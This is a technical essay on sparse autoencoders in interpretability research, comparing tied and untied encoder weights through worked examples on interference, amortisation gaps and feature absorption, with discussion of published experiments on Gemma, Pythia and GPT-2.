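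That result supports the expectation behind tying, at least for pure reconstruction. But this network had another set of weights for dealing with interference, so turning its encoder rows away from the decoder directions would have helped less. It also had fewer latents than input dimensions. Interference is harder to handle with a one-step encoder that has many more latents than dimensions.

### Does the reconstruction come out the right size?

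In a comment on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Robert Huben, a co-author of the tied paper, offered a quick check on whether tied weights are expressive enough. He suggested that if one ignores the biases and the ReLU, a tied autoencoder can reconstruct its input as long as its encoder matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top W = I$, which many matrices do.

In the notation used here the condition is $W_d W_d^\top = I$, and unit-length columns can't satisfy it when $n > m$. The matrix $W_d W_d^\top$ is the sum of $d_i d_i^\top$ over all latents. Each term has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so the total trace is $n$, while the trace of the identity is only $m$. If the directions are spread evenly, the sum stretches every direction by the same factor, and that factor must be

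$$W_d W_d^\top = \frac{n}{m}\, I$$

With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the autoencoder without its ReLU and biases would return eight times its input. Shortening the columns to length $\sqrt{m/n}$ would reduce this factor to 1, but nearly every latent would then contribute a little to every reconstruction, so the code would not be sparse.

So the ReLU and the biases have to remove the excess. In the three-colour example, if only red is active, the readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the three contributions add up to $(\tfrac32, 0)$, which is $n/m = \tfrac32$ times the input. The ReLU deletes the two negative readings and leaves $(1, 0)$, which matches the input. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about their toy network, where negative interference is harmless as long as only one feature is active. But if red and green are both active, the ReLU deletes blue's reading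 and the output is only half the input.

In higher dimensions, many overlaps are positive, so the ReLU alone isn't enough. Suppose there are 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with one feature active at strength 1. Without the ReLU, the other latents together add about 8 along the feature's direction. The ReLU removes roughly half of this by setting latents with negative readings to zero, but the output is still about five times the input. A negative bias can remove the rest. The typical overlap is about 0.044, so a bias of −0.2 sets nearly all the wrong latents to zero, and the right one activates at 0.8.

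The bias needed to suppress interference grows with the number of active features. If ten are active at strength 1, the interference on an inactive latent has a standard deviation of about $0.044 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.14$. A bias three standard deviations below zero, about −0.42, reduces the correct latents to about 0.58 on average, and a tied encoder with unit-length rows can't scale them back up. Huben's check therefore passes only in a loose sense. Tied weights can reconstruct sparse inputs well, but only because of the nonlinearity he set aside, which leaves an error that grows as inputs become less sparse.

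### Removing a feature from the activation

Huben's other argument concerns ablation, in which a researcher removes a feature from a model's activation to see what changes. Suppose a latent with unit direction $X$ activates at 5 on an activation $A$, so the reconstruction contains $5X$. To ablate the feature, the researcher replaces $A$ with $A - 5X$. If the weights are tied, the latent's activation falls by $5\,(X \cdot X) = 5$, to 0, and the reconstruction loses the same $5X$ that was removed from $A$. Any further change in the reconstruction comes from other latents whose directions overlap with $X$.

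Now suppose the latent reads along $X$ but writes along a different unit vector $Y$. Subtracting $5X$ still turns the latent off, but the reconstruction loses $5Y$, so the ablation adds an error of $5X - 5Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, this error has length about 3.2, over half the length of the edit.

The researcher can avoid the discrepancy by subtracting $5Y$ instead, which removes the same vector from both the activation and this latent's contribution. The latent's reading then drops by $5\,(e_i \cdot Y)$, so it falls to zero if $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Unit-length tied weights guarantee that condition, but an untied encoder can meet it too. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, an encoder row of length 1.25 is enough. Clean ablations are therefore a reason to want $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$, which is a much weaker condition than $e_i = d_i$.

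Silencing a latent is also different from removing the feature. With red and green both at strength 1, the tied red latent activates at $\tfrac12$. Subtracting half a unit of red silences it, but leaves the other half in the activation and raises the green latent's reading from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$. Cunningham and colleagues ablated latents in this way, lowering the activation along a latent's direction only until the latent stopped firing. Ablating a latent that fires on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. We would hope to see that effect, but we can't tell from it how much of the feature remained.

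### How a network reads its own features

In the same discussion, Aidan Ewart, another co-author, gave a further argument, which he tentatively attributed to Hoagy Cunningham. The argument is that a language model's MLP probably extracts a feature by taking a dot product with the activation, and tied weights resemble this more closely than untied weights do.

However, an untied encoder also takes a dot product, and differs from a tied one in which direction it uses. If anything, the resemblance to how a network reads its own features favours untying. An MLP neuron takes the dot product of the activation with its own input weights, and nothing requires these to equal the direction along which an earlier layer wrote the feature. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues does read features with the transpose of the matrix that writes them, but only because its designers built it that way.

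Huben asked why, if the aim is just to find some sparse code, we should stop at untying the weights and not give the autoencoder more layers as well. He suggested making its architecture as similar as possible to the language model's. By that standard, it is natural to stop at one layer of freely learned weights followed by a nonlinearity, as in the first half of a standard MLP.

Ewart agreed that more expressive power isn't the goal in itself. He noted that Anthropic had found an iterative sparse coding method that reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders at the same sparsity, but produced dictionaries that worked less well. He doubted the argument from resemblance, though, because an untied encoder can still compute something very simple. For example, it can subtract the reading along one feature's direction from the reading along another's, which could remove noise.

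## How an independent encoder cancels interference

Ewart's example, in which a latent subtracts one feature's reading from another's, is a small example of what an untied encoder can do and a tied one can't. The argument starts with the decoder. If latent $i$ fires at its feature's true strength $a_i$, the reconstruction is correct for every combination of features only if $d_i = g_i$. Accurate latents therefore determine the decoder directions, regardless of the encoder.

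The encoder has a different job. Latent $i$ should respond at full strength to its own feature and not at all to any other:

$$e_i \cdot g_i = 1, \qquad e_i \cdot g_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i$$

A tied encoder with unit-length rows always meets the first condition, but it breaks the second for every feature that overlaps with $g_i$. In an untied encoder, adding any vector perpendicular to $g_i$ to $e_i$ leaves $e_i \cdot g_i$ at 1, so the encoder can use such a vector to reduce the overlap between $e_i$ and neighbouring features.

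Neel Nanda draws the same distinction in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He calls the decoder's direction the "representation" direction and the encoder's the "detection" direction.

Even when features overlap, a different encoder direction may not detect a feature better, because turning the encoder away from one overlapping feature can turn it towards another. The benefit depends on how the features are arranged.

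### Two features with cosine 0.6

Suppose the decoder has correctly learned two features, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. Each is either absent or present at strength 1, so there are four possible activations. A tied encoder reads the first feature as

$$d_1 \cdot x = a_1 + 0.6\,a_2$$

With no bias, the first latent fires at 0.6 when only the second feature is present. A bias of −0.6 stops this, but also lowers the latent's activation in the other cases.

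| Features present | True strength of the first | Tied, no bias | Tied, bias −0.6 | Untied, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

With the bias, when only the first feature is present, its activation is 0.4. The reconstruction is then $0.4\,d_1$, which falls short of the target by $0.6\,d_1$ and gives a squared error of 0.36. The error is the same when only the second feature is present. When both are present, the error is zero because the interference adds back exactly what the bias subtracts.

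A smaller bias of −0.3 reduces the squared error on a lone feature to about 0.07, but the wrong latent also fires, at 0.3, and the error when both features are present rises to about 0.29. No single bias is right for all four cases, because a constant bias can't cancel interference that depends on which features are present.

The last column of the table uses the encoder direction

$$e_1 = \frac{d_1 - 0.6\,d_2}{0.64} = (1,\ -0.75)$$

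The encoder vector's dot product with $d_1$ is $(1 - 0.36)/0.64 = 1$, and its dot product with $d_2$ is $(0.6 - 0.6)/0.64 = 0$. It therefore recovers $a_1$ exactly in all four cases and at any other strengths. It needs neither a bias nor the ReLU to do this.

This encoder direction is about 37° from $d_1$ (a cosine of 0.8). Its length is 1.25, so random noise in the activation reaches the latent 1.25 times as strongly as it would through a unit-length tied row. For two features with cosine $\rho$, cancelling the interference completely multiplies noise by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 2.3, so completely separating near-duplicate features may add more error from noise than it removes from interference.

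Ewart had in mind features that overlap but never occur together, and for these a simple difference also works. The encoder direction $2.5\,(d_1 - d_2)$ gives $2.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 1$ for the first feature alone and −1 for the second alone, which the ReLU turns into 0. The difference fails when both features are present, because the readings along $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1.6 and cancel, leaving the latent at 0. It also multiplies noise by 2.2. Subtracting only 0.6 of the second reading is safer and doesn't require the features to be mutually exclusive.

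If two features never occur together and each has a fixed strength, the encoder can separate them without a new direction. An encoder row of $2.5\,d_1$ with a bias of −1.5 also reads 1 for the first feature alone and 0 for the second. This fails once strengths vary, because the first feature at half strength would read $1.25 - 1.5$, which is below zero. Changing the direction can distinguish a weak first feature from a strong second one, but a threshold can't, because it only separates strong readings from weak ones.

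### What tied weights do about overlap

So far the decoder directions have stayed fixed. A tied autoencoder can also reduce interference by moving them, which changes the dictionary it learns.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, set out the options in one equation. An active latent has $f_i = e_i \cdot x + b_{e,i}$. Write the activation as the reconstruction plus a residual $r$, leave out the decoder bias, and rearrange:

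$$0 = (e_i \cdot d_i - 1)\,f_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot d_j)\,f_j \;+\; b_{e,i} \;+\; e_i \cdot r$$

The four terms, which must sum to zero, are the error in how the encoder scales the latent's own activation, the interference from other active latents, the bias, and the encoder's response to the residual.

With tied, unit-length weights, the first term is zero. The last term is also zero if the latents reconstruct the activation as well as the active directions allow, because the residual is then perpendicular to every active $d_i$. That leaves only the cross-talk and the bias, so without a bias the cross-talk must be zero. If the strengths of the active latents vary enough from input to input, this requires their decoder directions to be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams conclude that training pushes tied weights towards perpendicular directions only among latents that fire together.

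In the two-feature example, a tied encoder can spread its two directions from 53° to 90° apart by turning each outwards by about 18°. Two perpendicular unit vectors in a plane reconstruct every point exactly, so the error falls to zero. But neither direction now matches a feature. When only the first feature is active, one latent fires at 0.95 and the other at 0.32, and the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.26. The interference has moved from the encoder's readings into the decoder's directions, and the reconstruction score doesn't reflect it.

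Real autoencoders have biases and penalties, which weaken the pressure. In experiments on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that the more constrained designs did reduce overlap among latents that fire together. Adding a bias, letting the encoder rows change length, or giving the encoder its own directions each let more of the overlap remain. Nobody knows Pythia's true features, so these results don't show which dictionary is closer to them. But if the network's features overlap when they occur together, the tied design pushes the dictionary to misrepresent them.

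### The least-squares detector

With noise or more features, exact cancellation may cost too much or be impossible. A more general target is the linear reading with the smallest average squared error, which means choosing $e$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - e \cdot x - b)^2\big]$$

This is ordinary linear regression, and its solution is $e_i = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, a_i)$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the features' strengths are uncorrelated with one another, then $\mathrm{Cov}(x, a_i)$ is just $g_i$ times the variance of $a_i$. Taking $d_i = g_i$ gives

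$$e_i \ \propto\ C^{-1} d_i$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $d_i$ along high-variance directions more than the parts along low-variance ones. For example, let $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, with a variance of 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second. Then $C^{-1}d = (0.08, 0.6)$, which has a cosine of 0.70 with $d$. The best detector relies almost entirely on the second axis because other features make the first axis noisy, even though most of the feature lies along the first.

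In the two-feature example without noise, the formula again gives $(1, -0.75)$. If we add random noise whose variance in every direction equals the variance of each feature, the best direction becomes $(1, -0.29)$, and its cosine with $d_1$ rises from 0.8 to 0.96. As the noise grows, the best direction approaches $d_1$. So tied weights have the right direction both when features don't overlap and when noise is much larger than the interference from overlap.

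If strengths are correlated, $\mathrm{Cov}(x, a_i)$ also contains the directions of the correlated features. A feature that usually accompanies feature $i$ then counts as evidence for it, which lowers the average error but makes the latent less specific. The formula indicates which way an encoder should tilt, but we can't expect a trained encoder to match it exactly, because training doesn't use $a_i$, the latents pass through a ReLU, and the loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error.

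### When untying changes no direction

No encoder can meet both conditions for every feature when there are more features ($n$) than dimensions ($m$). The dot products $e_i \cdot g_j$ form an $n \times n$ matrix. The two conditions require ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which would give it rank $n$. But the vectors have only $m$ dimensions, so the rank can't exceed $m$.

For uncorrelated features, the best linear reading of feature $i$ explains a share $\mathrm{Var}(a_i)\, g_i^\top C^{-1} g_i$ of its variance. Without noise, $C = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(a_i)\, g_i g_i^\top$, so the shares add up to the trace of $C^{-1}C$, which is $m$, and their average is $m/n$. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the average is 12.5%, regardless of how the features are arranged or how the encoder is trained.

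Tied and untied encoders both need the ReLU and sparsity to remove the interference that a linear readout cannot. Shi and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, in line with $m/n = \tfrac12$. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

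Suppose the features are evenly spread and equally variable. The sum of $g_i g_i^\top$ is then $(n/m)\,I$, as in the earlier check on the size of the reconstruction, so $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying $d_i$ by $C^{-1}$ changes its length but not its direction, so the best linear detector has the same direction as the tied one.

The three colours at 120° are an example of this. Turning the red detector away from green turns it towards blue, so turning it doesn't reduce interference on average. The best linear encoder row for red is $\tfrac23\, g_{\text{red}}$, a shorter copy of the tied row.

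If green's strength has four times the variance of red's or blue's, the best red detector turns about 19° *towards* green. The overlap between red and green is negative, so turning this way brings the detector closer to perpendicular to green. It also increases the interference from blue, but that matters less because blue's strength varies less.

So an independent encoder direction is useful to the extent that features cluster or differ in how much they vary. Elhage and colleagues' toy models had suggested that features repel one another and spread out evenly, which is close to the worst case for untying. Bricken and colleagues abandoned this view after finding that related features cluster in their dictionaries. They suspect the main reason is that features that lead the model to predict similar tokens need similar directions.

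A commenter on Nanda's post measured how much the decoder directions clump in one of his autoencoders, leaving out latents that almost never fire. The cosine between two decoder directions had a variance of 0.002, compared with about 0.0005 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so overlaps were typically about twice as large as chance would produce.

Suppose three features have pairwise cosines of 0.6 in a 512-dimensional space that also holds about 4,096 evenly spread features of the same variance. These background features act like noise with eight times the variance of a single feature in every direction. The least-squares formula then lowers the cosine between the three encoder directions from 0.6 to 0.48. Each encoder direction tilts only slightly from its own decoder direction, and the cosine between them stays above 0.99.

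That tilt is very small, but the ReLU should increase it, because a negative bias already removes much of the faint background interference, leaving close neighbours as the main source of error. The calculation still shows that two encoder directions can move apart noticeably while each stays near its own decoder direction.

### The base64 latents

The best-known observed case involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The smallest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 latents, has one latent for such strings. Their 4,096-latent autoencoder has three. One activates more on tokens made of letters, and another on tokens made of digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded its strongest examples and found that they contained ASCII text.

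The three latents have similar decoder directions, as one would expect, since they promote largely the same next tokens. The exception is that the digit latent doesn't promote more digits, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token rarely follows another. But the encoder has to tell the latents' inputs apart, and the letter and digit latents are close to Ewart's case of overlapping features that seldom occur together.

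Bricken and colleagues report that the encoder directions of the three latents are similar, but further apart than the decoder directions. They say that this prevents cross-talk between the latents, and that it is a general pattern among latents with closely related decoder directions. A tied encoder couldn't do this without also moving the decoder directions apart.

A partial tilt fits the least-squares account. If the encoder completely cancelled the interference between two features with cosine 0.6, their encoder directions would have a cosine of −0.6 and point mostly away from each other. Encoder directions that stay similar suggest that the encoder balances interference from a feature's close neighbours against interference from everything else in the activation.

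But Bricken and colleagues don't report the angles between encoder and decoder directions, and they don't compare against a tied autoencoder, which has no tilt. The tilt also doesn't prove that the encoder is cancelling interference, because feature absorption, in which a general latent learns not to fire where a more specific one does, can also turn encoder directions away from their decoder directions.

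### How far apart the two directions are

Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens of activations from the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Excluding latents that almost never fire, he found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The distribution had two slight peaks, near 0.5 and 0.75, which he couldn't explain. He took the median as empirical evidence that the two directions do different things and that designers should not tie them.

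The figure does establish that training, left free, doesn't keep the two directions equal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. It is also far from unrelated, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. (One blemish is a bug that let the lengths of the decoder columns drift from 1, which Nanda says may have affected his other results.)

It is much weaker evidence that the difference cancels interference. If an encoder direction completely cancels one neighbour, whose decoder direction has cosine $\rho$ with the latent's own, its cosine with the latent's decoder direction is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Reaching 0.5 this way would require $\rho = 0.87$. Cancelling many random directions could also lower the cosine to 0.5, but they would have to span three-quarters of the dimensions. Unequal variances, as in the example with variances of 10 and 1, are perhaps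 a more likely cause. A median over latents can't distinguish these possibilities because it contains no information about neighbours. A more direct test would check whether $e_i \cdot d_j$ is reliably closer to zero than $d_i \cdot d_j$ for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions.

Some of the difference probably comes from weight the encoder puts on weakly active neurons rather than from neighbouring features. Anthropic found that almost every encoder direction in its 2023 autoencoders, not only those of the nearly silent latents, puts weight on the neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. This weight can act as the extra negative bias described earlier, and it lowers the cosine with the decoder direction.

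Directions in which the activations never vary are another possible source. The gradient on $e_i$ is a multiple of the centred activation, so plain gradient descent would leave the component of $e_i$ along such a direction roughly unchanged. If the encoder is initialised randomly, part of its initial value can remain after training without affecting any latent.

The size of the gap also varies between autoencoders. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the same cosine in two public suites. For Gemma Scope, trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama Scope, trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average is well below the Gemma values at every depth. The suites differ in model and training recipe, so we can't tell from this comparison what causes the difference. Liu and Deng conclude that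 the encoder and decoder directions carry different information, but they don't test whether the encoder cancels interference.

A commenter on Nanda's post looked at the dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$, which depends on length as well as angle. In a plot by Bricken and colleagues, it clusters tightly around 1 for latents that fire reasonably often, and the commenter found much the same in Nanda's autoencoder. A dot product of 1 is the first condition on a good detector. If the decoder column has unit length and the cosine is 0.5, a dot product of 1 implies an encoder row of length 2. The encoder row thus seems to give the right response to its own feature while also having a large component perpendicular to the decoder column. Cancelling interference would require this, but useless perpendicular weight would look the same.

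Nanda's recommendation also depends on the assumption that a latent which lowers the training loss is a better latent. A tied autoencoder might reconstruct slightly worse but match the network's features more faithfully. Measuring the cosine in an untied autoencoder can't show whether this is so, because it doesn't compare that autoencoder with a tied one.

### One linear step

Even a perfectly trained independent encoder computes each latent from one dot product, a bias and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues describe it as an amortised, linear approximation to a multi-step sparse coding algorithm. "Amortised" means that the autoencoder learns one function and applies it to every input, instead of solving a new optimisation problem each time. The amortisation gap is the reconstruction accuracy lost by doing this, for a fixed decoder and a given sparsity. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments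 Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and well enough trained, to return the best sparse code for each activation.

Untying removes the interference entirely in the two-feature example, but it can't with three colours in a plane. Suppose a red latent must output 1 both for red alone and for red with green. Adding green then makes no difference, so $e \cdot g_{\text{green}} = 0$. The same reasoning with blue gives $e \cdot g_{\text{blue}} = 0$. But green and blue span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The latent would then have the same output for every input, so it couldn't activate for red without also activating for green.

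Sparse coding can solve these cases with a second step, as shown earlier for red and green.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general result. It assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that any two features can occur together, and that the projection meets compressed sensing theory's conditions for recovering the features. The proof again uses the table of readings $e_i \cdot g_j$. If the encoder gets every single feature and every pair right, all the off-diagonal entries must be zero, so the table has rank $n$. But its rank can be at most $m$, because the encoder's input has only $m$ dimensions. The proof leaves out the biases, but the same steps work with them included.

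The theorem applies equally to tied and untied encoders, so it limits what untying can achieve. It is a worst-case result showing that no such encoder can exactly recover every sparse combination, but an encoder could still do well on nearly all the combinations that occur. O'Neill and colleagues make this point to reconcile their theorem with earlier proofs that simple autoencoders succeed with high probability on random sparse data.

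Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. For sparse optimisation, linear growth is enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

### How large the gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with known features. Most of their experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They compared four ways of computing the latents: a standard encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer (an MLP), sparse coding from scratch, and a trained autoencoder whose latents they further optimised for each input. They scored each method by the average correlation between each true feature and its matched latent.

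When the encoders were trained to match the true latent activations, which removes the decoder from the problem, the widest MLP beat the standard encoder by about 0.1 in correlation. The difference was slightly bigger in a larger version with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active. With the true decoder supplied instead, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and optimising the latents for each input scored highest.

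When the methods had to learn everything, however, the standard encoder, the MLP and the per-input optimisation recovered the latents about equally well, and sparse coding scored over 10% higher. The MLP and sparse coding learned decoder directions about 10% better than the standard autoencoder's. A weak encoder can therefore harm the decoder trained alongside it, and improving the encoder afterwards may not undo that harm.

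These numbers may not carry over to language models. The features were uncorrelated, and the data for the last comparison had only 1,024 training examples. The paper describes drawing the active strengths from a normal distribution, which would make half of them negative. Sparse coding as defined in the paper can output negative numbers but a ReLU latent can't, which may explain some of sparse coding's lead. None of the four methods had tied weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap untying had already closed.

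O'Neill and colleagues then trained three autoencoders with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. The MLP encoder beat the standard one on reconstruction and sparsity, with a normalised error of 0.055 against 0.061 and 31 active latents against 36. But 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the standard encoder. Sparse coding, with 100 optimisation steps per batch, had a higher error of 0.070 with about 19 effectively active latents. They say they hadn't optimised sparse coding for that scale.

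O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a stronger encoder makes latents harder to understand. GPT-4o wrote and tested descriptions of 500 latents from each method. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and around 0.6 for the other two methods. With roughly equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.67, so a score around 0.6 is poor. They don't know why the MLP encoder did so much better.

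Bricken and colleagues limited the encoder to one linear step because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model can't access, since the model doesn't solve hard optimisation problems to read its own activations. O'Neill and colleagues consider one linear step too restrictive, because a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. Their high scores show that a stronger encoder can produce latents that are easy to describe, but not that GPT-2 uses those latents. Bricken and colleagues' worry applies less to untying the weights, because untying adds no extra step.

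The gap also appears in larger language models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with its most compressed decoders frozen, replacing the trained encoder with an iterative pursuit algorithm raised the loss-recovered score by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B.

According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a one-pass encoder's error is largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies. An independent encoder direction can also help most when features are correlated or clustered. An untied encoder may therefore improve most on a tied one for such features and still fall furthest short of the best sparse code.

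## Feature absorption: when the encoder learns exceptions

An encoder whose direction can differ from its decoder direction can cancel interference, but it can also learn exceptions to its own feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs that have the feature, because a latent for a more specific feature represents the general feature's direction instead.

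The paper's main example comes from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier for them. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the language model can spell the word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) detects the S. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

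Latent 1085 also supplies the missing "starts with S" information. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter and switched off one latent at a time. Without latent 1085, the model's score for S fell by more than 6 relative to its average score for the other letters. Every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before switching it off, the effect disappeared.

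A researcher who looked only at the examples on which latent 6510 fires would not see this gap. If a latent that seemed to track deception had a similar gap, a researcher could wrongly conclude that deception was absent whenever the latent did not fire.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards it

Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent feature ("starts with S") and a child feature ("is the word *short*"). The child occurs only with the parent, and both have strength 1, so the activation is either $p$ or $p + q$. Two sets of weights each reconstruct both activations perfectly.

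| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent: encoder, decoder | $p$, $p$ | $p - q$, $p$ |
| Child latent: encoder, decoder | $q$, $q$ | $\sqrt2\,q$, $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ |
| L1 cost on $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| L1 cost on $p + q$ | 2 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |
| Active latents on $p + q$ | 2 | 1 |

In the absorbed solution, the parent latent's activation is $(p - q)\cdot(p + q) = 0$ when the child is present, so the child latent has to reconstruct both features. It does this along the diagonal between them. The diagonal of a unit square has length $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is $\sqrt2$ for one latent, compared with 2 for two latents firing at 1. This lowers the penalty by 0.59 on every input that contains the child, with no loss of accuracy.

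Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss by giving the parent latent the encoder $p - \delta q$ and the child latent the decoder $q + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), while the L1 penalty on $p + q$ falls from 2 to 1. Their proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. With the column held at unit length, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt2$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

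In this example, $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a tied encoder would read both exactly. The 45° angle between the parent latent's encoder and decoder comes entirely from the sparsity penalty.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a toy BatchTopK autoencoder, which instead keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs. In this setup, representing two features with one latent leaves room for another latent to fire.

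### What tying prevents

Before the bias, a tied latent along $p$ has the value 1 on both $p$ and $p + q$. The bias shifts both values equally, so it can't turn the latent off on one input without turning it off on the other. Tied weights therefore can't produce the exception in the table.

A tied autoencoder can still pick other directions. The pair $(p + q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p - q)/\sqrt2$ is perpendicular, so it also reconstructs everything in the plane perfectly. On $p$, both latents fire at 0.71, for a total L1 penalty of 1.41. On $p + q$, only the first fires, and the penalty is again 1.41. If a fraction $r$ of the parent's occurrences include the child, the average penalty per occurrence is $1 + r$ with the true features and $\sqrt2$ with the rotated pair. The rotated pair has the lower penalty once $r$ exceeds $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 41%.

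In that case one tied latent, with direction $(p - q)/\sqrt2$, does learn an exception, because it fires on the parent alone but not on the parent with the child. But its decoder direction also contains $-q$, so a researcher can see the exception by inspecting the decoder. Training may also never reach this solution, because a small rotation away from the true features raises the loss, and only a larger rotation lowers it.

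### The toy experiments of October 2024

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up to the absorption paper, tested this on data with known features. The first setup had four perpendicular unit-length features in 50 dimensions. One fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. An untied autoencoder with four latents was trained on 100 million activations.

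When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four in both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then let one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The parent latent's decoder still matched the parent, but its encoder gained a negative component along the child. The child latent's encoder matched the child, and its decoder became a mixture of both features. On an input with both features, the parent latent did not fire and the child latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly the $\sqrt2$ that the derivation predicts. The two independent features were unaffected.

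Real features vary in strength, so the researchers next gave the parent's strength a standard deviation of 0.1, which produced partial absorption. With the child present, the parent latent fired at 0.20 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.10 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The child latent fired at 1.37 each time. It responds only to the child, so it always writes the same amount of the parent, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. From these numbers, the fixed amount appears to be about 0.8, two standard deviations below the parent's average. This makes sense because a ReLU latent can add to the reconstruction along its direction but can't subtract from it.

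In a third variation, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The outcome then depended on the sparsity penalty.

| Features present | Parent latent, L1 coefficient 0.005 | Child latent, 0.005 | Parent latent, 0.02 | Child latent, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the higher penalty, the parent latent stopped firing on inputs with both features. This now made the reconstruction less accurate, because the child latent also added some of the parent feature to it when that feature was absent.

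The child latent's encoder also picked up some of the parent's direction, which the researchers couldn't explain. A likely reason is that the latent now needs a different activation for each of the two inputs. If its decoder direction is $(p + q)/\sqrt2$, the best activation is $\sqrt2$ for $p + q$ and 0.71 for $q$ alone, close to the 1.40 and 0.70 in the table. The two inputs differ by $p$, so the encoder needs a component of about 0.71 along $p$ to produce the difference in activation. A negative bias can then keep the latent's activation at zero for $p$ alone.

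In every case, absorption left the encoder and decoder different, so the researchers tried tying their weights. In the original setup with a parent and child, the tied autoencoder recovered all four features. The child accompanied the parent 20% of the time in this setup, well below the 41% above which the rotated pair has a lower sparsity penalty.

They then placed ten features in nine dimensions so that the features overlapped. The parent fired on 25% of inputs. The other nine features each fired on 5%, and one of them fired only when the parent did. The untied autoencoder again showed absorption, and the tied one again recovered every feature. But the tied autoencoder's reconstruction error was no longer zero, which is expected when features overlap.

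This is an easy test of superposition, because the researchers had optimised the directions to overlap as little as possible. The overlaps were about 0.1 in size, close to the Welch bound of $1/9 \approx 0.11$ for ten directions in nine dimensions, so the directions were spread almost perfectly evenly. This arrangement is close to the symmetric case described earlier, in which tying does little harm, and unlike the clustered features of language models.

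### The dispute over untied weights

One commenter on the post agreed that untied weights are a "weird hack" but said that removing them makes autoencoders much less sparse on real problems. The commenter added that the latents untied autoencoders find are mostly interpretable and useful, so perhaps both designs are the wrong way to infer sparse features and researchers should return to Bayesian methods.

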